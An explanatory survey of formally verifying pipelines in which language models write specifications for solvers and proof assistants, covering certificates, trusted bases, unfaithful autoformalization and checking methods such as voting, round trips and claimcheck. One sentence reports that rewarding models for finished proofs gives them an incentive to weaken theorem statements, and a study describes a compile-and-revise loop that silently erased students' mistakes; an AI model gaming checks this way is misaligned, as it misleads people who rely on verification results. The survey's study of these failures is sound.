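# Formal verification of pipelines that combine language models, solvers and proof generation

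## The stages of the pipeline and what an end-to-end guarantee would say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or plan meets a precise statement of what it must do. The statement has to be in a formal language, where every expression has one fixed meaning, and a computer checks the proof. For decades specialists wrote both the statement and the proof by hand, which mostly confined the method to software and hardware where mistakes are very expensive. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write text on request, have greatly reduced this work. A person can now describe a goal in ordinary words, and a model will write the formal statement, pass it to other programs that search for a result, and often write the proof too.

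Together, these programs form a pipeline that begins with words and ends with something running on a machine. Calling the whole pipeline "formally verified" doesn't specify which steps anyone has proved correct, and how much has been proved varies considerably from step to step.

The formal statement of the goal is called the *specification*. *Autoformalization* is a model's translation of ordinary language into a formal language, and a specification is *faithful* if it means what the person who stated the goal meant. A *solver* is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formal constraints, or reports that there are none. SAT solvers (short for "satisfiability") work on formulas whose variables are either true or false. SMT solvers (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handle numbers, arrays and other richer objects. The *encoding* is the specification written in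 the solver's input format. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of the definitions, statements and proofs that people or programs write in it. All proofs must pass through one small part of the software, the *kernel*, so a mistake elsewhere cannot by itself let a false theorem through, though kernels have had bugs of their own.

### Who may open the payroll records

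A company gives access to its payroll records by group, choosing among finance (F), audit (A) and operations (O). An administrator explains the goal to a language model. Finance or operations must have access to prepare payslips, and audit or operations must have access for the yearly check. Contractors belong to operations and must not see payroll. As few groups as possible should get access.

Let each letter stand for "this group gets access", with ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". A faithful specification then consists of three conditions, or *clauses*, together with the instruction to make as few letters true as possible:

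(1) F ∨ O

(2) A ∨ O

(3) ¬O

There are eight ways to grant or deny access to three groups. Clause 3 removes the four that include operations. With O false, clause 1 forces F and clause 2 forces A, so a solver immediately finds the only solution, which is access for finance and audit.

Now suppose the model omits clause 3. It could easily do so, because the administrator's sentence about contractors concerns people, and turning it into a rule about a group takes a small inference. The solver then receives only clauses 1 and 2, which Operations satisfies alone, with one group in place of two. No other single group satisfies both. The solver correctly reports O as the best answer, the proof that no smaller answer works is valid, and the access system applies the answer correctly. The contractors can therefore read everyone's salary, even though every step after the first was correct.

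*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for this kind of task, which turns access rules written in words into policies in Cedar, a language for authorization. The paper is concerned with policies that compile and read well but grant access nobody approved. In one example, a musician lets her band download the tracks of a new album. If the data model gives each user a role, and the rule requires the role "band member", members of every band in the system can download the album. A data model that records which band made the album and who plays in it lets the rule admit only her band. No later check can reveal the error in the first version, because every later check uses the data model's vocabulary. The missing clause 3 causes the same problem. Clauses 1 and 2 don't mention contractors, so a program that compares answers with those clauses cannot detect that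 contractors were left out. AutoCedar therefore has a person or another model review each small piece of the specification before any model writes the policy.

### Checking each answer instead of verifying the program

The later steps are easier to guarantee, for a reason that predates language models. Solvers are large programs and are very hard to prove correct. But a user relying on a particular answer needs only a justification for that answer, and the solver can output one with it.

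*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the general theory. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust that y is right. A certifying program also returns a *certificate* (or witness) w that y is right for x. A separate and much simpler program, the *checker*, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects.

Their first example asks whether every point in a network can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, which gives the user no evidence that the answer is right. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring, and the checker tests each line. If the answer is no, the program returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate along a loop, which is impossible when its length is odd, so one such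 loop proves that the network can't be coloured this way. The checker confirms that the lines exist in the network, that they form a closed loop and that their number is odd.

Every network without a valid colouring also contains an odd loop, which is why the program can always produce a certificate. The user does not need to know this theorem to trust a given certificate, only the easier fact that an odd loop rules out a colouring. This is the difference between completeness and soundness. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it accepts every true claim of its kind. An unsound checker is dangerous, but an incomplete one, or a solver that writes bad certificates, only leaves the user without some answers.

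The approach entered practical software through LEDA, an algorithm library developed by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. A bug in its module for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines persuaded them to make certificates a design principle. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also point out that a certifying program is tested every time it runs, while conventional testing is limited to inputs whose correct output is already known.

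The checker must still be trusted, but it is small enough that a full proof of its correctness is realistic. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) gives such proofs for typical LEDA algorithms, using an automatic verifier for the checker's code and the proof assistant Isabelle for the mathematics showing that an accepted certificate guarantees a correct answer. However, *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) notes that in planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, some certificates must be so long that checking them can take as long as finding the answer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

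In the company example, the answer "finance and audit" is its own certificate, because setting F and A true and O false satisfies all three clauses. The claim that no single group would be enough can't be checked this way. Philipp (2026) observes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a solver can show anyone a solution it finds, but has nothing similar to show for "no solution exists" or "this is optimal". The solver has to write out a derivation instead. To derive the claim here, assume that at most one group gets access. Clause 3 makes O false, then clause 1 makes F true, and clause 2 makes A true. Two groups then have access, which contradicts the assumption. A checker confirms each line from the earlier lines it cites and never has to search. Real certificates for SAT solvers work in much the same way but can have millions of lines.

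Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, extended the idea from answers to programs. They wanted an operating system to run machine code from an untrusted supplier at full speed inside its core, called the kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In their method, *proof-carrying code*, the operating system publishes a safety policy with three components: a procedure that computes, from any piece of code, a logical formula whose truth implies that the code is safe; the rules of inference that a proof may use; and a precondition stating what the code may assume when the system calls it. The supplier sends the code with a proof. The operating system recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.

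That recomputation ties the proof to the code. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will very likely change, and the old proof will no longer prove it. In the rare case where the proof still matches the formula, the altered code also obeys the operating system's policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, small routines that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether an application wants it. Their system validated each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further checks, about ten times faster than filters run by the standard interpreter of the time. The proof checker was about five pages of C. They described the theorem prover that produced the proofs as a toy, and it sometimes needed a programmer's help. This did not weaken the guarantee, because only the stranger supplying the code used the prover.

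The safety theorem covers only a simplified mathematical model of the processor, which leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, and it assumes that the operating system satisfies the precondition. Assumptions like these make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself checked.

Current systems with language models use the same arrangement. In *ProofSketcher* (2026), a model drafts the outline of a proof, and a kernel turns the outline into a list of statements to prove. The trusted base consists of the kernel, a certificate checker and the component that stores and replays finished proofs. The language model and the solvers are outside the trusted base, so an error by the model leads only to a rejected draft.

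But ProofSketcher receives its theorem in formal notation, just as Necula and Lee's operating system defined its own safety policy. In a pipeline that starts from ordinary language, the untrusted producer also writes the formal statement to be proved, so the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### The chain of conditions

A guarantee that runs from the administrator's words to the access system would need four conditions to hold together:

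1. *Meaning.* The specification allows only outcomes the person would accept.
2. *Encoding.* Every solution of the encoding decodes to an outcome that the specification allows.
3. *Answer.* What the solver returned is a solution of the encoding.
4. *World.* The running system does what the answer says, under stated assumptions about the world.

Let W be the set of outcomes the person would accept, S the set the specification allows, E the set of solutions of the encoding, and d the decoding that turns a solution back into an outcome. The first three conditions are S ⊆ W, d(E) ⊆ S and a ∈ E, where a is the solver's answer and ⊆ means "is contained in". Together they imply that d(a) is in W, so the person would accept the outcome. The fourth condition extends this conclusion from the mathematical description to the running system.

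Each condition allows a different kind of evidence. The answer condition is the easiest, since a checker can settle it for every run. The encoding condition relates two formal objects, so a proof is possible. Engineers can prove the translator correct once, or they can check each of its outputs, which is called *translation validation*. Translation errors are mundane. SAT solvers expect numbered variables, so the payroll clauses might be written as "1 3", "2 3" and "-3". If the encoder drops the minus sign, the last clause requires operations to have access instead of forbidding it. A decoder that confuses 2 and 3 turns "finance and audit" into "finance and operations".

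The meaning condition has no such proof, because W is not a formal object. It exists in the administrator's head, and may be incomplete even there. People can review the specification, test it on examples and compare independent translations. These checks raise confidence, sometimes by a lot, but none gives the same assurance as the checker's verdict on the answer.

The conditions also have to be about the same objects. In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) found that leading tools for verifying multiplier circuits don't ensure this. These tools split the work between algebra and a SAT solver, and each half has its own certificate and checker. Both checkers can accept even when the circuit is wrong. The algebra checker gets its description of the circuit from the tool it is checking, so a faulty transcription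 yields a valid theorem about some other circuit. Also, no checker confirms that the SAT solver proved the fact assumed in the algebraic proof. Kaufmann and Saccomani's remedy, which resembles Necula and Lee's recomputed formula, is to have the proof assistant Lean read the circuit file itself and derive everything else from it.

Older work on requirements addresses the world condition. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) places requirements in the environment, outside the machine. He treats a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that gives the builder enough information to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. The computer scientist Pamela Zave, who developed a framework for requirements with him, separately adds domain knowledge, the facts about the environment that connect the specification to the requirement. In the payroll case, the requirement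 is that no contractor reads payroll, and the specification has ¬O. The fact connecting them is that contractors belong to operations *and to no other group*, but the administrator stated only the first half. If a manager later adds a contractor to finance, that contractor can open the records even though all three clauses are satisfied and every certificate is valid.

A careful guarantee therefore states its conditions. When Philipp's system, which has language models build verified checkers for solvers, reports a property as certified, it means only that the property holds for the input as a trusted parser reads it, relative to a fixed specification and assuming the items on a published list. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) defends this kind of conditional guarantee as "the only honest characterization of any system that processes natural language", and argues that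 it improves on a confidence score because an auditor can see the condition and reject it. That seems right if the auditor is able to judge the condition, but an administrator who does not read logic will not spot a missing ¬O in a list of several hundred clauses.

### "No solution exists" and "this is the best"

Suppose instead that the solver reports, with a valid certificate, that there is no solution, so E is empty. The administrator wants to conclude that no acceptable arrangement exists, meaning that W is empty, but the meaning and encoding conditions do not imply this. They require only that S lies inside W and d(E) inside S, and an empty set lies inside every set. A specification that forbids every outcome therefore meets the meaning condition even when acceptable arrangements exist.

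Concluding that W is empty because E is empty requires the reverse containments, W ⊆ S and S ⊆ d(E). The specification must allow every outcome the person would accept, and every outcome it allows must correspond to some solution of the encoding.

A model might read "finance or operations" in the payslip rule as "finance and operations" and write two clauses, F and O, instead of F ∨ O. The clause O contradicts clause 3, and a two-line certificate proves that the specification has no solution. The company wrongly concludes that it cannot prepare payslips without showing them to contractors, although access for finance and audit would have been allowed. The same thing can happen one step later, in the encoding. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026), which describes a system that imports solver certificates into Lean, warns that an encoding bug can make constraints unsatisfiable even when the original problem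 has solutions, and that the certificate does not reveal the bug.

To prove that a solution is optimal, one must show that it is valid and that no better one exists. Szeider gives a small example, in which the numbers from 1 to n are coloured with two colours so that no sum a + b = c has all its members in one colour (a and b may be equal). The largest n for which this works is 4. Giving 1 and 4 one colour and 2 and 3 the other shows that 4 is possible. Showing that 5 is impossible requires a refutation of the constraints for n = 5, which takes 17 lines, and a proof that those constraints would have a solution if a colouring existed.

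The positive half uses the conditions in their original direction, and the negative half uses them in reverse. The negative half also requires the encoding to rank outcomes as the person does, so that any better outcome would have a better objective value. This half alone fails if, for example, the company has moved its contractors out of operations but the model still writes ¬O because of an old document. The solver then returns finance and audit. That result is acceptable to the administrator, and nobody sees anything they should not, but the claim that two groups is the minimum is false because operations alone would now be enough.

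Abdulaziz and Kurz used Isabelle to prove both directions for one encoder. Their program takes a planning problem and a maximum length and writes a SAT formula, and a decoder turns a solution of the formula back into a plan. One theorem states that every plan the decoder returns is valid. The other states that if a plan within the maximum length exists, and the encoder succeeds, then the formula has a solution. They then used the verified encoder to test Madagascar, a leading planner of the same type, and found that Madagascar sometimes reports that no plan of a certain length exists when one does. This kind of bug could plausibly survive in a mature tool because a user who is wrongly told that no plan exists has nothing to try, while a bad plan fails as soon as someone tries it. They gave up speed to get the proof, and their encoder is about ten times slower than Madagascar's.

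A pipeline that delivers only negative results can drop the original direction of the encoding condition. Kaufmann and Saccomani, for example, use a SAT solver to search for a counterexample to a claim about a circuit, and they prove only that any real counterexample would satisfy the formula given to the solver. If the solver found a spurious solution, the verification would fail, but no false theorem could result.

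Many security questions have this form. Philipp's examples include the absence of an attack on a protocol and the absence of a timing leak in a piece of hardware. In the payroll example, we would ask a solver for a contractor who can open the records and hope for the answer "none". Whether we can trust that answer depends entirely on the reverse direction. If the specification leaves out the contractor who joined finance on Monday, the solver will report "none" with a valid certificate, even if that contractor can open the records.

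## How a formal specification can miss the goal

A specification can be too weak, too strong, or both. It is too weak if it allows something the person would reject (S ⊈ W in the notation of the previous section), which makes the solver's answers unreliable. It is too strong if it rules out something the person would accept (W ⊈ S), which makes the solver's reports of "no solution" unreliable.

### Too weak, too strong and empty

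Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the model specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. It would still pass if the specification also required every number in the output to come from the input. To exclude this program, the specification must require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

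Now suppose the model includes that rule but writes that each number must be *larger* than the one before it. This is too strong. If the input contains 2 twice, no output is valid, so no program can meet the specification, even though such a list is easy to sort.

Every program meets a specification that applies only to impossible inputs. Cornish and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found the same fault in mathematics when they gave translation models reasoning steps with deliberate errors. One step went from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51, where the right value is 45. A model called Kimina wrote a Lean statement in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement covers no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of it with any number in place of 51. Other models silently replaced a wrong value with the right one, or dropped the content and stated that 12 =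 12. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that rewarding a model for finished proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the statement.

A theorem's hypotheses limit what it claims, so omitting one makes the claim broader and possibly false, whereas omitting a requirement from a program's specification weakens the specification. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty, and is false because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it states only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is true of any function, because x can be y itself.

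The false version at least causes trouble later, when nobody can prove it. The trivial version gets a proof immediately.

### Conventions and ambiguous words

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean compiles the definition, but this shows only that the statement is well formed. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Buzzard notes that any mathematician who knows Lean would see the mistake, and that no proof of the statement would compile.

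*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, lists similar traps. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A missing pair of brackets can change what an expression means. Textbooks leave out conditions that their readers take for granted, so a literal translation omits them too.

A two-line statement is easy to inspect, but many statements depend on long chains of definitions. Buzzard's examples include a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code, and a statement of the classification of finite simple groups with about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions behind the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a system from the company Axiom proved it. A proof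 is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, such as allowing zero in Fermat's theorem, but little evidence against mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove.

A model can also misread ordinary words. In the payroll goal, "finance or operations must have access" presumably permits both, but a model might read "or" as "exactly one of" in both the payslip rule and the audit rule. While operations is excluded, the solver still returns finance and audit, so the misreading does no harm and nobody notices it. If the contractors later leave operations and the company decides that finance and operations should both have access, the solver will report that this is impossible.

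Sometimes the error is in the original statement. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of translation into Lean, flags 18 statements in its benchmark that are false as written, lack necessary context or use an undefined term. One refers to an interval "as above" but never defines it. A translator can reproduce such a mistake or guess at a correction, and only the person who wrote the statement can say whether the guess is right.

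### How often it happens

Tolmach and Klaus report that an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful. A pipeline that treats compiling as success would accept many unfaithful statements.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines specifications for 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. Three language models each received a problem in words and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a language for annotating C code. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

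If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make that proof fail. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications for wrong programs into five categories:

- *Correct*: the specification matches the problem, and the program fails verification.
- *Wrong*: the program fails, but the specification misstates the problem.
- *Misled*: the program passes because the specification describes what the faulty code does.
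- *Weak*: the program passes because the specification demands too little to expose the bug.
- *Other*: none of these labels could be assigned reliably.

They labelled 50 specifications from each model by hand:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 12 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 3 |

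Misled and weak specifications make up exactly half of each sample. The samples were presumably balanced on purpose, because in the full set only 5 to 17% of the well-formed specifications, depending on the model, let a wrong program pass verification. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often wrong programs pass, but it is more useful for showing how they pass. In 48 of the 75 cases the specification copied the program's bug, and in the other 27 it required too little.

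For the full set, Wang and colleagues tested the specifications automatically, by running each program on up to 40 test cases and recording whether the specification rejected the runs with wrong outputs and accepted those with right ones. The results agreed only moderately with the human labels. By this measure, about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification, whichever model wrote it.

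GPT-5.5, the stronger model, did much better than GPT-5.4-mini on everything except faithfulness. It wrote well-formed specifications for 81% of the wrong programs, compared with 54%. The program then failed verification, as it should, in 77% of all cases, compared with 45%. But the share of faithful specifications was 26%, compared with 25%. A proof can also fail because the specification is wrong or the solvers run out of time, so failure alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. GPT-5.5 also wrote more elaborate specifications, and 42% of its well-formed ones were classified as "other". Some of those may be faithful, so its real lead in faithfulness may be larger.

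Feedback from the verifier had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tried a method in which the model first works out the requirement from the words alone, then added rounds of revision using Frama-C's output and another model's judgement. For GPT-5.5, the revisions raised the share of correct programs that passed verification from 22% to 33%, but the share of faithful specifications on wrong programs went from 28.4% to 27.8%. The other two models improved on both measures, so revision can help, but a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee more faithful specifications.

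In one example, a problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and Frama-C verified the program at once. When the prompt also included the problem, GPT-5.5 wrote out the step-by-step definition, which follows the problem statement more closely, but the solvers could not complete the proof. A pipeline that keeps any specification that verifies would keep the copied formula, even though a wrong formula copied from the code would verify just as easily.

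Current systems may do somewhat better than these figures, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and newer models are now available. But contest problems are shorter and more precise than companies' software requirements.

A specification can also accurately state a result other than the intended one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Although OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, a reader who assumed that it did would be wrong about roughly one in eight of the papers with code. The first check Buzzard recommends for any Lean proof is to compare the theorem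 in the code with the one in the paper.

### Is faithful translation possible in general?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no algorithm can always translate mathematical text faithfully. Their main example is a passage from an imaginary textbook whose author picks a polynomial p from a numbered list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

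The identity holds for every number. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r does not exist and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to refuse in that case, so the translator must first find out whether there is an n without a solution.

A theorem about polynomial equations makes this question extremely hard. For any computer program, one can construct a polynomial equation with at most nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Asking whether the equation has no solution for some n is therefore the same as asking whether the program runs forever on some input.

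The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input, and no algorithm can solve it in general. Suppose a machine could solve it anyway. The machine could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one on which the program runs forever, but if there were no such input, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method available to the machine avoids this, so the translator's question is strictly harder than the halting problem.

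Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" lead to harder questions, and there is no hardest level. Bastounis and colleagues therefore describe faithful autoformalization as harder than any computational problem, in a technical sense. They measure a problem's difficulty by how many nested limits an algorithm needs to solve it. The halting problem needs one, because an algorithm can answer "no" until the program halts and "yes" from then on, and its answers eventually settle even though nobody can tell when. The textbook example needs two. No fixed number of limits would be enough for a translator that handled every level.

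The proof assumes at least nine unknowns and a list containing every polynomial with whole-number coefficients. It also assumes that the translator must always answer with either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to give that answer.

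Another option is to write the missing fact as an explicit hypothesis, as in "if n is the smallest number with this property, then…". This statement is true whether or not n exists, and a reader can see what remains to be shown. It may not count as faithful by their standard, since the textbook assumes that n exists, but a careful human translator would probably write something similar.

A limit on a general method also doesn't rule out settling particular cases. Bastounis and colleagues give a Lean translation of their example for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. It uses a library function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty here, so the code sets n to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the proof. A reader could miss this, but can see from the polynomial that x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Similarly, programmers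 can prove that some programs halt, even though no general method can decide this for every program. The payroll specification has only eight possible outcomes, and its difficulties come from the words "contractors" and "or", which are outside the theorem's scope.

A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* acknowledges that no formal argument can settle whether a definition captures an informal idea, but says people seldom disagree about this in practice.

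The practical evidence in the paper by Bastounis and colleagues is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta's paper reported that one of the books was 56% formalized, but a Lean user who examined it found no target statement without a fatal error.

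### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Bastounis and colleagues also examined OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version, and described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results, but the two differ in places. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs order m + 5, so it proves slightly less. A later bound involving the pressure also differs, and the Lean proof derives it differently, avoiding a theorem that the paper cites without proving.

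Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, but object that it does not show that the written proof is correct. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

Both points can be true. To settle whether the equations blow up, only the final statement and its definitions have to be faithful. A lemma that needs five extra derivatives works as well as one that needs four if the theorem still follows, and Lean has checked that it does. Similarly, nobody needs the solver's proof in the payroll pipeline to follow the administrator's reasoning. But a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 as printed can't rely on the Lean version to justify it.

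The mismatch matters most when the goal is to check the written argument itself. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it treated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the Lean version would not compile until the system corrected the slip. The system had instructions to preserve students' mistakes, but its loop of compiling and revising removed them.

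Apart from any question about Lean, OpenAI's theorem solves the prize problem as officially written, but not the one that most specialists wanted solved. The official statement, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, offers a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI proved blow-up for that version. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of the equations without a force, and that OpenAI's method works only with a very artificial force.

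## Checking a specification against the goal it came from

A solver can compare two specifications, but it cannot compare a specification with a goal stated in words. A language model can compare two texts or judge whether a text and a formula agree. The methods below combine these comparisons in different ways.

### Sampling and voting

The simplest method is to have a model translate the same goal many times and keep the most common result. Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, so a solver first groups the equivalent ones, and the pipeline keeps a formula from the largest group. To compare two formulas, the solver searches for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If none exists, they are equivalent. Given one payroll specification with clause 3 and one without, it would find such a situation, namely access for operations alone.

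Voting works if the model's mistakes differ enough that none gets many votes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they do not. A programming exercise asks for the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The model Qwen3.6-Flash translated the exercise 30 times. Five translations were correct, but eight made the same mistake of allowing the answer −1 for every list. The vote therefore selects a specification that is too weak. It accepts a faulty program that stops its search one position early and so returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is position 1 (counting from 0).

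Drawing more samples would not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of which reading the model produces most often. If a model usually overlooks the sentence about contractors, most of a thousand translations will omit clause 3.

Dai and colleagues try to keep the model from repeating the same mistake across specifications by having it write them in two artificial languages, which they call *contrapuntal*. Their program collects ten ordinary translations and cuts the formulas into fragments in two ways, and each set of fragments becomes the building blocks of one language. It chooses the cuts so that both languages can express all ten formulas but no formula has the same structure in both. For the payslip rule F ∨ O, one language might have the blocks "F or …" and "O", and the other the blocks "… or …", "F" and "O". The model writes ten specifications in each language, and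 the pipeline accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

The tests used two sets of programming problems, the fairly easy HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the right outputs and exposed every faulty program in the test. With GPT-5.4 mini, 50% of the accepted specifications for LiveCodeBench were correct, compared with 26% under voting. On HumanEval+ the figures were 44% and 36%. The method clearly beat voting, but about half of the specifications it accepted from this model were still wrong.

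It also accepted a specification less often than voting did, for 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks compared with 73%, and for 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks compared with 49%. Accepting none was often right, since the initial translations included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

Using two artificial languages reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Among pairs of wrong specifications for HumanEval+, 25% were equivalent when both were written in the ordinary language, and 22% when they were written in different artificial languages. For LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10% to 6%. One reason some shared mistakes remain is that both artificial languages come from the same ten translations. If none of the ten excludes operations, neither language has a building block for excluding them, and two specifications without clause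 3 can easily agree.

### Translating the specification back into words

A round-trip check starts with a single translation, in which one model call turns the goal into a formula. A second call turns the formula back into words, and a third turns those words into a new formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Depending on the model and the body of law, 45% to 67% of the rules passed at first. When a rule failed, a model examined all four texts, identified the first step that had lost meaning, and had that step and the later ones redone. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed failures poorly. It identified the first translation as the faulty step in 83% of its diagnoses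 for traffic law and 97% for wildlife law, mostly because it was prompted to check that step first. When Claude Opus 4.6 made the diagnoses instead, GPT-5.2's pass rates reached 91% and 95%.

A pass shows only that the two formulas agree. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that if the first translation drops a condition and the last one reproduces the omission, the check passes. This is the normal outcome when the later steps are accurate. Suppose the model omits clause 3 from the payroll specification. A perfect translation back into words describes only clauses 1 and 2, and a perfect translation of that description back into a formula gives the same two clauses. The round trip reveals a mistake in the first step only if a later step doesn't reproduce it.

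Passing the round trip is still some evidence that a formula is faithful, presumably because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard every time. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had minor faults. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the first translation is often faithful even when the round trip fails.

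*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares the new description with the original goal, which the round trip never does. It needs only two model calls. The first model describes the formula in plain English without seeing the goal. The second, the judge, decides whether the description and the goal mean the same thing. In the payroll case, the description would say that finance or operations has access and that audit or operations has access. The judge would have a good chance of detecting that the contractors are missing.

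The first model must not see the goal because a reader who knows what a formula is supposed to say tends to read that meaning into it. In one example, the goal is a method that removes the first element of an array. The specification has the right form but the wrong index, since it says that the result equals the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model, which had not seen the goal, described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the judge detected the mismatch with the goal.

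To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a goal and a formal statement, written in the program-verification language Dafny or the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The usual way to make unfaithful pairs is to damage one side of a correct pair, but a judge can then score well just by noticing which statements look edited. Amster and colleagues therefore also rewrote faithful statements in ways that keep the meaning, for example by adding a double negation or "and true". These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs. Dafny and Lean proved that each rewrite in their respective languages is equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, a general logical argument covers each type of rewrite.

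The score is *macro recall*, the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. Guessing would score about 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees the goal and the formula | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same call with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
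| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the formula | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck's judge also receives the list, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 4 to 6 points. Most of that comes from accepting more of the faithful statements. For Lean the share of unfaithful statements rejected actually fell, from 95.9% to 88.4%, so claimcheck let through almost three times as many bad Lean statements as the single call with the list. A pipeline that treats a missed error as worse than a false alarm might prefer the single call there.

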